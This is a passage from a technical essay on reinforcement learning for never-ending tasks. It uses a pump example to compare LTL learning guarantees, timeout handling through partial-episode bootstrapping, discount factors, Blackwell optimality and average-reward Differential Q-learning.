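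Another option is to fix the sampling budget and accept whatever accuracy results. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) that returns a policy and an ε, but this ε can be as large as 1, which gives no information about the policy. This can happen with the pump. After a thousand fast steps without a failure, it is reasonable to conclude that the failure probability is below about 0.003. But the always-fast policy has a satisfaction probability of 1 if the failure probability is exactly zero and 0 otherwise, so the interval for its satisfaction probability still runs from 0 to 1.

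### Telling the learner how rare a rare event can be

The most common assumption in this literature is a known lower bound, p_min, on every non-zero transition probability. It rules out the ever-smaller values of p that the impossibility proof depends on. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) explains how the bound helps with reaching a target. From any state that can reach the target, some transition brings the agent one step closer. Because that transition has probability at least p_min under the assumption, the learner will see it with high probability within a bounded number of samples.

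With p_min, the absence of an event becomes evidence that it can't happen. Suppose the engineer knows that each step in fast mode either can't break the pump or breaks it with probability at least 0.001. If fast mode can break the pump, a failure would occur within 2,302 fast steps with probability at least 90%. Without p_min, no number of uneventful steps would justify treating fast mode as safe.

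But the guarantee depends on the assumed number being right. If the true failure probability is one in a million, the pump will survive those 2,302 steps with probability 99.8%. The learner would then treat fast mode as safe, although it is certain to break the pump eventually, and nothing in the data would show that the assumption was wrong.

Some algorithms instead start from knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. This is enough for the pump. An engineer who knows that fast mode can break the pump and steady mode can't should choose steady, whether failures occur once in a thousand steps or once in a billion. This knowledge may be easier to defend than p_min, because it can come from the machine's design. In a larger system, however, the best policy usually depends on the probabilities too.

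Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, bound the number of samples needed more exactly. They study requirements to visit some states infinitely often, optionally subject to a second requirement of the same kind. For example, a robot might have to maximize the probability that it keeps servicing a set of locations, while holding the probability that it always returns to its charger above some threshold. The table lists their result with those for other objectives. All the results assume a generative model, omit logarithmic factors, and have nearly matching lower bounds.

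| Objective | Samples per state and action |
|---|---|
| Discounted reward | 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Average reward | (B + h)/ε² |
| Reaching a target that the agent then never leaves | B/ε² |
| Visiting a target infinitely often | 1/p + B/ε² |

Here B bounds the expected time before a run settles into states that it keeps revisiting. For the pump under always fast, that expected time is 1,000 steps, the average time to a breakdown. The quantity h measures how much early rewards vary before the long-run average dominates, and p is a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities.

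Only the last row contains 1/p, and Wagner and colleagues prove that this term is unavoidable. To see why, suppose a different machine has one setting that never delivers and another that delivers with probability one in a million on each step, after which the machine returns to idling. The machine settles almost at once under either setting, so B is tiny. The settings' average rewards differ by only about a millionth, so either is acceptable under that objective. For G F deliver, however, the second setting succeeds with probability 1 and the first with probability 0, and the learner needs on the order of a million samples to tell them apart.

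### Recurrence time as the missing number

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, propose measuring how quickly a system shows its long-run behaviour. Under a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, every run of a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits every state of some such set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all such policies.

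Under always steady, the pump alternates between ready and resting, so it visits both twice almost immediately. Under always fast, the final set contains only the broken state. With ε = 0.05, the pump takes about 3,000 steps to reach that state, so T is about the same.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, takes T as an input, along with ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. It runs on the product of the MDP and the automaton for the requirement, and works as follows:

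1. Count how often each action in each state has led to each next state. A pair of state and action counts as known after k samples.
2. Build a model of the system from these counts, in which every unknown pair leads straight to permanent success.
3. Compute the best policy for this model and run it for T steps from the initial state.
4. Update the counts and repeat, until the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps. Then return the policy.

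Step 2 makes the algorithm explore. Any pair it hasn't tried enough looks perfect in the model, so the computed policy leads to it. For the pump, this means trying fast mode repeatedly until the counts include enough breakdowns.

With a suitable k, the returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor is 6 because a policy's satisfaction probability in the model can differ from its true value by up to 3ε, and the proof uses this bound twice. The total number of samples is on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

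These bounds are far from practical. For the three-state pump with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 78 billion samples of each state and action to get a policy within 0.3 of the best. Perez and colleagues also found the bounds loose in their experiments. In a gridworld where the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap, the product had 12 states and T was 19. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it return was optimal, which suggests that k was much larger than necessary. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, small values of k were usually enough.

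It is also hard to see how an engineer would know T. For the pump, T is about three times the average time to failure, so knowing T amounts to knowing the failure probability. Perez and colleagues bound T with a formula based on p_min, but for the pump it gives 22 billion steps instead of 3,000. T is most useful when physics or experience shows that a system settles quickly whatever the controller does.

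### Counting the losses during learning

A PAC guarantee describes the policy at the end of training. Regret measures the shortfall along the way. If v* is the best achievable satisfaction probability and v₁, v₂, … are those of the policies used in successive episodes, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (v* − v₁) + (v* − v₂) + … + (v* − v_K)

A learner that never improves has regret proportional to the number of episodes, K. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

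Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, present the first algorithm with this property for LTL objectives. The algorithm uses a known p_min to learn which transitions are possible. This reduces the LTL objective to reaching some states while avoiding others. In each episode, the algorithm then computes a range of plausible values for every transition probability, picks the policy that would do best under the most favourable values, and runs it until a deadline, after which the system resets. The deadline keeps a bad policy from running forever without reaching either a target state or one it should avoid.

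The regret grows in proportion to √K, so halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many episodes. With this bound, an engineer can stop training once the guaranteed average shortfall is small enough, whereas a guarantee of eventual convergence provides no stopping rule. Majumdar and colleagues also report that their algorithm converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC in a gridworld.

Regret here is defined over infinite runs, even though every episode is finite. An episode that uses the always-fast policy adds the full 1 to the regret even if the pump survives until the deadline, because the policy satisfies the objective with probability 0. This loss cannot be measured directly, and the algorithm can bound it only because it is given p_min.

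The resets matter as well. Earlier low-regret algorithms could learn from one unbroken run, but only in a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other. Majumdar and colleagues note that even when the original system is communicating, its product with the automaton generally isn't. For example, once the pump's automaton has entered *dead*, repairing the pump doesn't return the automaton to *working*.

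### Discounting the logic itself

The remaining option is to keep LTL's syntax but change what its formulas mean, so that events in the distant future count for little. Littman and colleagues did this in 2017 with geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps. For instance, "eventually goal" might have a 10% chance of expiring at each step.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues, in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, study a version in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each run instead of being true or false. With a discount factor λ below 1, the basic cases are:

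- F p has value λⁿ if p first holds after n steps, and 0 if it never does.
- G p has value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps, and 1 if it never does.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two values.

Every formula of this kind has a PAC guarantee. With λ = 0.99, two runs that agree on about their first 300 steps differ in value by at most 0.05, whatever happens later. The learner can therefore cut the task off at that point and use an algorithm for finite tasks, without knowing the transition probabilities.

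"G p and F ¬p" is a contradiction in LTL, but in the discounted version, a policy can earn about half the maximum score by keeping p true for 69 steps and then making it false. If different operators in a formula have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. With a single discount factor, finite memory is enough, and a reward machine can express the formula exactly.

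For the pump, the discounted requirement can reverse the ranking of the two policies. With λ = 0.99, always steady has a value of 0.990, which is below 1 because the pump rests on every second step, so each delivery after the first comes a little late. Always fast has an expected value of 0.910 when the failure probability is 0.001, so always steady ranks higher. But if fast mode fails only once in a million steps, the value of always fast rises to 0.9999 and it ranks above always steady, even though always fast is certain to break the pump eventually and always steady never breaks it.

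The ranking changes at a failure probability of about one in 10,000. Raising λ to 0.999 lowers this threshold to about one in a million but makes the cut-off ten times as long. The engineer still needs to know how rare failures are to choose λ, although the learner no longer needs that information as an input.

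## Training in episodes for a task that does not end

The low-regret algorithm of Majumdar and colleagues runs each policy until a deadline and then resets the system. Most training in simulation works this way too, even when the controller's real task has no end. The engineer picks a time limit, such as 200 or 1,000 steps, and the simulator resets the system when a run reaches it.

### Why engineers cut up an endless task

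One reason to train in episodes is to give the controller more varied experience. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles. They reset each simulated robot when it fell or after 20 seconds (1,000 steps), so that it kept meeting new terrain. A robot that had walked past the edge of its terrain started its next episode on harder terrain.

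Resets also get the learner out of dead ends. Wan and colleagues mention Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that can't stand up after falling, so in a single unbroken run it would learn almost nothing after its first fall. The pump likewise breaks at most once per run, but a thousand 200-step episodes of fast mode contain about 180 breakdowns, enough to estimate the failure probability fairly well.

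The third reason is parallel simulation. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots at once on one graphics processor and trained a walking policy in under 20 minutes. Each robot ran for only 24 time steps between policy updates, so one full episode spanned about 42 updates.

This creates a problem if all the copies start together. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the first update uses data only from the start of the task, the next only from the following slice, and so on until every copy resets at once. By the time the early slice comes round again, later updates may have overwritten what the network learned from it. The paper's solution is to start the copies at different points in the episode, which improved learning speed and final performance on simulated robotics tasks.

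### Two ways for an episode to stop

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe the most widely used software interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments. It distinguishes two events:

- *Termination* depends on the state. The system has reached a point, such as success or failure, after which there is no more reward to earn.
- *Truncation* depends on the clock. The task could have continued, but the experimenter stopped the run.

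An episode terminates when the pump breaks, and the broken state correctly gets a value of zero. If the pump is still working at step 200, the time limit only truncates the episode, and the pump has the same value as it did at step 198.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the agent loses nothing by crashing just after it. If it is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which makes the last lap somewhat slower.

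A time limit can also be a real part of the task, like the known scrapping date in the first version of the pump problem. Reaching it then counts as a termination, but the agent has to observe how much time remains. The best mode for a pump in the same state can be steady on one day and fast on another, and without knowing the remaining time the agent could not tell those days apart.

### What happens to the update target

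Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what goes wrong when software treats a truncation as a termination. The usual bootstrapped target is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. The common mistake and the correction, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping, differ in one case:

| What happened on this step | Target if a timeout counts as an end | Target with partial-episode bootstrapping |
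|---|---|---|
| The system really ended | r | r |
| The time limit stopped the run | r | r + γV(s′) |
| The run continued | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |

Suppose a pump is in steady mode with γ = 0.99, and the learner currently values a ready pump at 50. In a 200-step episode, the pump rests on every even-numbered step, earns nothing on that step, and is then ready again. For the first 99 rests, the target for the resting state is 0 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. For the last rest, at step 200, the mistaken target is 0, although the pump has done the same thing as on the earlier rests. The corrected target is 49.5.

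Nothing in the state distinguishes step 200 from step 198, so the learner averages these conflicting targets. Only one target in a hundred is wrong, but it lowers the estimate. The lowered estimate feeds into all the other targets, which lowers the estimate further. The value of a ready pump ends up at 33.7 instead of the correct 50.3.

The error also removes the main advantage of steady mode, because a pump still working at the timeout gets the same target as one that breaks on that step. The learner is therefore trained as if every pump breaks by step 200.

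Pardo and colleagues add that the apparent chance of an episode ending in a given state depends on the agent's own behaviour. If an agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, 1 in T of its steps there ends the episode. If it always leaves at once, none of them do. Data collected under earlier behaviour can therefore be misleading, which is a problem for algorithms that store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly.

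### Evidence that the correction matters

In the smallest of their experiments, three methods learned different policies from the same kind of episodes. An agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move costs 1, and episodes last at most three steps. Ordinary Q-learning, with timeouts treated as ends, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. An agent that was given the remaining time headed for the nearest goal if it was within reach and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for a three-step task. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the agent went for the goal worth 50 from everywhere, which is the best policy without a time limit, even though it trained only on episodes of at most three steps.

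Pardo and colleagues then tested simulated robots using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Another Hopper, trained to cover as much distance as possible in 300 steps and given the number of steps remaining, learned to throw itself forward just before the end. They call this a "photo finish". Diving is the right behavior for a 300-step task, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued.

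In another task, the agent pushes a cube to a target, which moves each time the cube reaches it, without end. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, roughly enough for one target, while tests lasted 1,000. The corrected version of PPO reached far more targets per test than the standard version. Earlier research had found that larger replay buffers seriously slowed learning in a gridworld. Handling timeouts correctly almost eliminated this effect.

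Later work found similar benefits from bootstrapping at timeouts in more demanding settings. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested it with a different algorithm and saw significant improvements, especially for two robots that often reached the time limit. When Rudin and colleagues trained their walking robot with and without it, they found that it raised total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough terrain and greatly reduced the error of the critic, the network that estimates values.

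Rudin and colleagues also note that learning can succeed without the correction. The mistake probably persisted for so long because a robot can still walk even if it performs 15% worse than it could. Pardo and colleagues suggest other reasons, such as time limits so long that agents rarely reach them, or discount factors small enough to hide the mistake.

### The pump in 200-step episodes

Suppose the engineer trains the pump's controller in 200-step episodes and scores each episode by its total output. Always running in steady mode delivers 100 units in every episode. Always running in fast mode delivers about 181 on average, and about 82% of its episodes have no failure. More episodes would make the 181 estimate more precise but wouldn't change the ranking. Steady mode delivers more only if the episodes last longer than about 1,600 steps.

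Partial-episode bootstrapping replaces this score with an estimate of the discounted reward over an endless run. The discount factor determines whether this changes the ranking. The table gives the values that one-step updates converge to for a ready pump when the learner evaluates each policy separately in 200-step episodes.

| Discount factor | Timeouts | Always steady | Always fast | Higher value |
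|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | treated as ends | 33.7 | 64.7 | fast |
| 0.99 | bootstrapped | 50.3 | 91.0 | fast |
| 0.9999 | treated as ends | 98.1 | 178.1 | fast |
| 0.9999 | bootstrapped | 5,000.3 | 909.2 | steady |

If the learner treats timeouts as the end of the task, no discount factor helps. Even without discounting, the values are 100 and 181, the same as the raw scores. With bootstrapping and a discount factor of 0.9999, the learner finds from 200-step episodes that steady mode is better in the long run, although no episode comes close to the 1,600 steps needed to observe this directly.

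But with a discount factor of 0.99, the bootstrapped values are also exactly right, and they still favour fast mode. At that discount factor, rewards more than a few hundred steps away have almost no weight, and a fast pump lasts 1,000 steps on average. Bootstrapping has corrected the timeout error, but the objective still gives too little weight to distant rewards. The ranking changes only when the discount factor is above 0.999.

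Bootstrapping also can't account for failures that never occurred in the episodes. If fast mode broke the pump once in a million steps, only about one fast episode in 5,000 would include a breakdown.

A cruder alternative is to keep each episode running past its nominal limit until discounting has made the remaining reward negligible. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the reward missed after k extra steps by r_max · γᵏ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step. The method is simple, but it needs many more steps when the distant future matters. To get the missing part of the pump's return below one unit, the engineer would need 459 extra steps with γ = 0.99, but about 92,000 with γ = 0.9999.

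### What the software does now

For years, the standard interface, then called Gym, returned a single "done" flag whenever an episode stopped. A program could tell whether a timeout was responsible only by checking a separate field, which many programmers didn't know about. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that when its developers searched Google in July 2022 for tutorials on DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, only one of the top four results handled timeouts correctly.

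Version 0.26 replaced the flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated". The developers sensibly rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because the bug produces no error message and only somewhat worse policies, so nobody would have noticed it.

Popular libraries now handle timeouts properly. Stable Baselines3's algorithms that learn from stored data do so unless the user asks for the old behaviour, according to the library's *RL Algorithms*. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics library whose PPO also handles them properly. The library can also end some episodes early at random when training begins, so that parallel robots don't all reset together. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrapping at time limits "standard off-policy practice".

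A programmer who knows the rule can still apply it to the wrong state. Many parallel simulators reset a finished copy immediately and return the first observation of the new episode. Bootstrapping from that observation assigns a worn or badly placed system the value of a fresh one. The documentation for the *rl-triton* library (2026) warns that after a truncation the next stored value belongs to the next episode. It also distinguishes a third case, in which a batch of data ends while the episode is still going.

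In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) name mishandled timeouts as one reason soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer, had lagged behind PPO in massively parallel simulation. Their version stores the last state before the reset and recomputes its value each time the algorithm reuses the transition, because a value saved at collection time would become outdated as the policy improved. This version matched PPO on all the legged robots they tried. They also changed how the algorithm explores and how quickly rewards propagate, so the results don't show how much the timeout correction contributed.

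### What resets hide

All of this makes the learner's estimate of the value of an episode's last state as accurate as its other estimates, but it doesn't help with states that no episode reaches.

Suppose running in steady mode wears out a bearing, which fails after 5,000 steps, and every reset fits a new one. In 200-step episodes, the bearing never gets past 4% of its life. If the learner doesn't observe the wear, a ready pump looks the same at step 200 as at step 1, so bootstrapping estimates the value of steady mode as if the pump could run forever. With γ = 0.9999, that estimate is 5,000, when the correct value is about 1,970. Adding a wear sensor would not be enough, because the learner would have no data on a bearing at 50% or 90% of its life.

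Heat in walking robots is a real example. Qian, Wan and colleagues (*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, 2026) had a robot walk with a 3 kg load under a conventionally trained policy. Its motors overheated and it stopped within about 7 minutes. With a policy that observed motor temperatures and lost reward for letting them get too high, the robot walked for more than 27 minutes without a thermal shutdown. A 20-second episode like those of Rudin and colleagues covers less than a twentieth of the time the robot took to overheat under the conventional policy.

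Lengthening the episodes would make training harder. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, note that motors heat up over periods that exceed "by orders of magnitude" those over which reinforcement learning can link effects to individual actions. They instead built a thermal model of the robot and used it to predict the temperature at which each motor would eventually settle. This prediction responds within a single stride to changes in how the robot walks, so they could base the reward on it and train without observing temperature. The approach seems promising for other kinds of slow accumulation, but it requires an engineer who already knows what is accumulating and can model it.

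Some quantities, like the Swimmer's ever-growing angle, drift without doing physical harm. Resets keep such a quantity near its starting value, so the drift appears only after deployment.

Resets also remove the need to recover from mistakes. Reda and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker from almost identical starting poses, and it scored about 2,460 from those poses. When they started it with joint angles drawn from half of each joint's range, its score fell to 199, while a policy trained on the wider range scored 1,793. The range of starting poses made little difference for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, probably because it settles into similar positions after a fall. But a controller that runs forever will eventually get into awkward states through its own errors, and it will have to recover without a reset.

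*ReBound* (2026), which studies fast driving without resets, points out that if a collision ends the episode, the learned value leaves out any reward after the collision. The learner then has no reason, beyond the reward on that one step, to prefer a scrape it could drive away from over a crash that leaves the car stuck.

Wan and colleagues trained some policies in episodes that ended at the first fall, and others in a continuing version of the task, where a fall incurred a 10-point penalty and the robot then started again. With soft actor-critic on a simulated humanoid, the continuing version produced a faster policy that fell far more often. It earned 8.0 per step, against 6.2 for the episodic policy, but needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps, against 1.4. In a follow-up, raising the reset penalty from 1 to 100 cut the number of resets from 215 to about 2, with almost no loss of reward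 per step before subtracting the penalty. A designer who sets the penalty too low may therefore get a controller that depends on resets, even when one that rarely needs them would do the job equally well.

### Signs of trouble

The most direct check is to run the trained policy for much longer than a training episode and plot its reward per step. If performance drops soon after the point where training episodes ended, the policy has probably learned something about the time limit or entered states it never saw in training. A change in behaviour just before the limit, like the Hopper's dive, suggests that the policy learned the limit. A slow decline long afterwards suggests wear, heat or drift.

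Such tests may have to be very long. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two controllers at the same speed. With the manufacturer's controller, the temperature reached 84 °C and the robot stopped after 34 minutes, whereas with the learned one the temperature levelled off at around 60 °C. Recording temperatures, positions and stock levels as well as reward helps, because a quantity that is still rising when the episode ends gives a warning long before anything fails. In simulation, this works only for quantities that the simulator models, so a simulator that omits motor temperature cannot show overheating.

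The engineer can also start test runs from the states where earlier runs stopped, not just from the usual starting states. During training, critic errors concentrated near the time limit, or results that get worse as the replay buffer grows, suggest that the code is treating timeouts as the end of the task.

Finally, the engineer can compare the policies at several episode lengths. For the pump, fast mode's lead shrinks from 81% at 200 steps to 26% at 1,000, which is a good reason to try a longer run.

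## Adding up reward over an endless run

The pump's steady mode scores higher if episodes are long enough, but no finite length is right for a pump that has to run forever. The engineer can instead score the whole infinite run by either its discounted return or its average reward, which is the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows. The two scores can favour different policies for the pump.

### The pump's discount threshold

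In steady mode, a ready pump earns 1, rests for a step, and is then ready again. Its discounted value V therefore satisfies V = 1 + γ²V. In fast mode it earns 1 and is ready again on the next step with probability 0.999, so V = 1 + 0.999γV. Solving these gives

V(steady) = 1/(1 − γ²)  and  V(fast) = 1/(1 − 0.999γ)

Steady mode has the higher value when γ² is greater than 0.999γ, which means when γ is greater than 0.999.

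| γ | Always steady | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 500.3 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000.3 | 909.2 |

The threshold is one minus the failure rate because the discounted return equals the expected total reward of a pump that has probability 1 − γ of being scrapped after each step. With γ = 0.99, the agent plans as if the pump had 100 steps left on average. On any step, the pump is then ten times as likely to be scrapped as to break down, so protecting it isn't worth giving up half the output.

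If fast mode fails once in a million steps, γ has to exceed 0.999999, so the engineer needs to know the failure rate to choose γ. The threshold also depends on how often steady mode delivers. If steady mode rested for nine steps between deliveries instead of one, the threshold for the original pump would rise from 0.999 to about 0.9999.

### Blackwell optimality

Always steady is the best policy for every γ above 0.999. A policy that stays optimal for all discount factors sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell-optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, outline the proof:

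1. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as in the two pump formulas.
2. The difference between two policies' values is then also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at finitely many values of γ. For the pump, it is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 0.999.
3. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, so there is a largest crossing point below 1. Above it, the ranking never changes.

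Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the point above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. For the pump it is 0.999. An engineer who knew this number could use any ordinary discounted algorithm with a larger γ and get the best long-run policy.

Raising γ until the learned policy stops changing does not reliably find the threshold, because a policy that has stopped being the best can become the best again at a higher γ. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the first option gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the second gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, for a value of 6γ − 8γ². The first option is better when γ is below 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again above 1/2. They show that the better of two policies can change any number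 of times as γ rises.

They also derive a general upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor for MDPs whose transition probabilities are all whole multiples of 1/m, for some known m. For the pump, m = 1,000 and the bound is about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹²², while the true value is 1 − 10⁻³. The bound is so loose because it has to cover every MDP of the same size. Knowing m also means knowing that no possible transition has a probability below 1/m, which is the p_min assumption again.

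Later work has improved such bounds, but some systems do need a γ extremely close to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reviews results showing that 1/(1 − γ) may have to be on the order of 2^(n/3) for a system with n states. With 300 states, that is about 10³⁰.

### The cost of a discount factor near 1

If the threshold is unknown, one problem with simply setting γ to 0.999999 is the amount of data required. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the data needed by some methods that learn without a model grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies that cube by a million.

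Errors can also take longer to shrink as γ approaches 1. When an algorithm repeatedly recomputes all its values from one another, each sweep is guaranteed only to multiply the largest error by γ or less. Reducing that error tenfold can take up to about 230 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and about 23,000 at γ = 0.9999.

A third problem is precision. Suppose γ = 0.9999 and the agent will run steady after its next choice. Choosing steady now is worth 5,000.25 and choosing fast once is worth 4,995.75, a difference of less than 0.1%. Raising γ further barely helps, because the relative difference approaches but never exceeds the failure rate, 0.001. A neural network whose estimates are off by 1% can't reliably pick the better mode. Kazemi and colleagues cite earlier research that found an approximator may lack the resolution to distinguish the best action from the others over long horizons.

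Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 for four algorithms on 15 continuing tasks with simulated robots and measured the final reward per step. Performance fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, even though the larger γ is in principle closer to what they were measuring. Some of the drops were tiny, but on a humanoid running task, soft actor-critic (SAC) lost 68% of its advantage over a random policy. The main exception was Swimmer, where two of the algorithms improved several-fold.

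Adding 100 to every reward hurt performance even more, lowering it in 59 of the 60 combinations. This shift can't change which policy is best in a continuing task, because every policy gains the same amount, but it adds 100/(1 − γ) to every value.

### Does discounting define an objective at all?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make a more basic objection in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when a table can store any policy. But a neural network or other compact representation can't express every policy. Among those it can express, one may be better than another from some states and worse from others, in which case "the best representable policy" has no clear meaning.

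A small hypothetical case shows the problem. A pump with no water sensor has to run at one speed all the time. High speed delivers 1 unit per step in clear water and nothing in silty water, while low speed delivers 0.4 in both. The water switches between clear and silty with probability 0.01 per step. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value from clear water | Value from silty water | Long-run average |
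|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Low speed | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

A pump with a sensor would switch speeds and do best from both states. Without a sensor, neither speed is better from both states, so the usual definition doesn't determine which speed is best, but comparing their average rewards does.

An obvious fix is to combine the state values into one score by taking a weighted average. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. The water is clear half the time, so high speed scores (9.2 + 0.8)/2 = 5 and low speed scores 4. Each score is the policy's average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. Naik and colleagues show that this holds for any γ, so the discount factor doesn't affect the ranking and the objective is equivalent to average reward.

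Q-learning, however, chooses the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximizing that score. For the two-mode pump at γ = 0.99, it picks fast, even though the score weighted by long-run visits is 50 for always steady and 0 for always fast. Always running fast leaves the pump broken for nearly all of an endless run.

The other natural choice is to weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. This does give a well-posed optimization problem, and researchers use it whenever they compare policies by discounted return from the starting states. Naik and colleagues reject it because it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless run, and the agent may never return to its starting states. I think this is a good reason to call it the wrong objective for a pump, but it doesn't show what their title suggests, that there is no objective.

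A best representable policy can also exist for γ close to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on shortening answers while keeping them accurate, shows that Blackwell-optimal policies exist within restricted finite classes of policies. This only partly answers the objection, because the result is for tasks that finish and a neural network's adjustable weights give it a continuum of policies rather than a finite class.

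Naik and colleagues accept that a large enough γ yields the best average reward when every policy is available. But they argue that nobody knows how large it must be, and that learning becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. The pump and the robot experiments support both points.

Discounted methods nevertheless work well on many continuing tasks. Wan and colleagues found that SAC, a discounted algorithm, earned more reward per step with continuing training than with episodic training on all five running tasks. This is probably because a bad step makes a robot stumble soon, well within the horizon of an ordinary discount factor. A breakdown that comes after 1,000 steps on average is a harder case.

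Discounting also remains the default in much of the field. The survey by Pan and colleagues defines a continuing MDP as one with a discount factor. Two of the critics, Naik and Sutton, later helped improve discounted algorithms, while treating γ as a setting of the algorithm and average reward as the goal.

### Average reward and differential values

Formally, the average reward (or reward rate) of a policy π from state s is

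r(π, s) = lim (1/n) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ]

where E is the expected value over runs that start in s and follow π. From the ready state, this is 0.5 for always steady and 0 for always fast. The ranking is right for any failure rate above zero, and the engineer has no discount factor to choose. The learner still has to find out that fast mode can fail.

A reward rate alone can't tell the agent which action to take now. A pump that is ready and one that is resting both have a rate of 0.5 in steady mode, although the ready one is about to deliver. The *differential value* of a state captures this. It is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the average from each:

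h(s) = E[(R₁ − r̄) + (R₂ − r̄) + (R₃ − r̄) + …]

For a ready pump in steady mode, the terms are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and so on. The running total alternates between 0.5 and 0, so the usual convention is to take its average, 0.25. For a resting pump the average is −0.25, so being ready is worth half a unit more than resting.

Discounted values contain the same information plus a large constant. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, use a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell:

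discounted value = r̄/(1 − γ) + differential value + a remainder that vanishes as γ approaches 1

At γ = 0.99, the ready pump's value of 50.2513 is the sum of a constant 50, which is the same for every state, and two parts that depend on the state, 0.25 and 0.0013. At γ = 0.9999, the constant is 5,000, and a network has to learn it for every state before the quarter-unit differences become visible.

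### Differential Q-learning, step by step

Ordinary Q-learning can't simply set γ to 1, because its estimates would grow without limit. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, solve this with Differential Q-learning, which keeps one extra number, an estimate R̄ of the best reward rate. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the algorithm computes an error and makes two updates:

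δ = r − R̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

The positive constant η sets how quickly R̄ changes.

The original pump doesn't meet the algorithm's conditions, because it never recovers from a breakdown. Suppose instead that a crew repairs it in 3,000 steps on average. The always-fast policy then works for 1,000 steps and waits for 3,000, so its reward rate is 0.25. The always-steady policy's rate is still 0.5.

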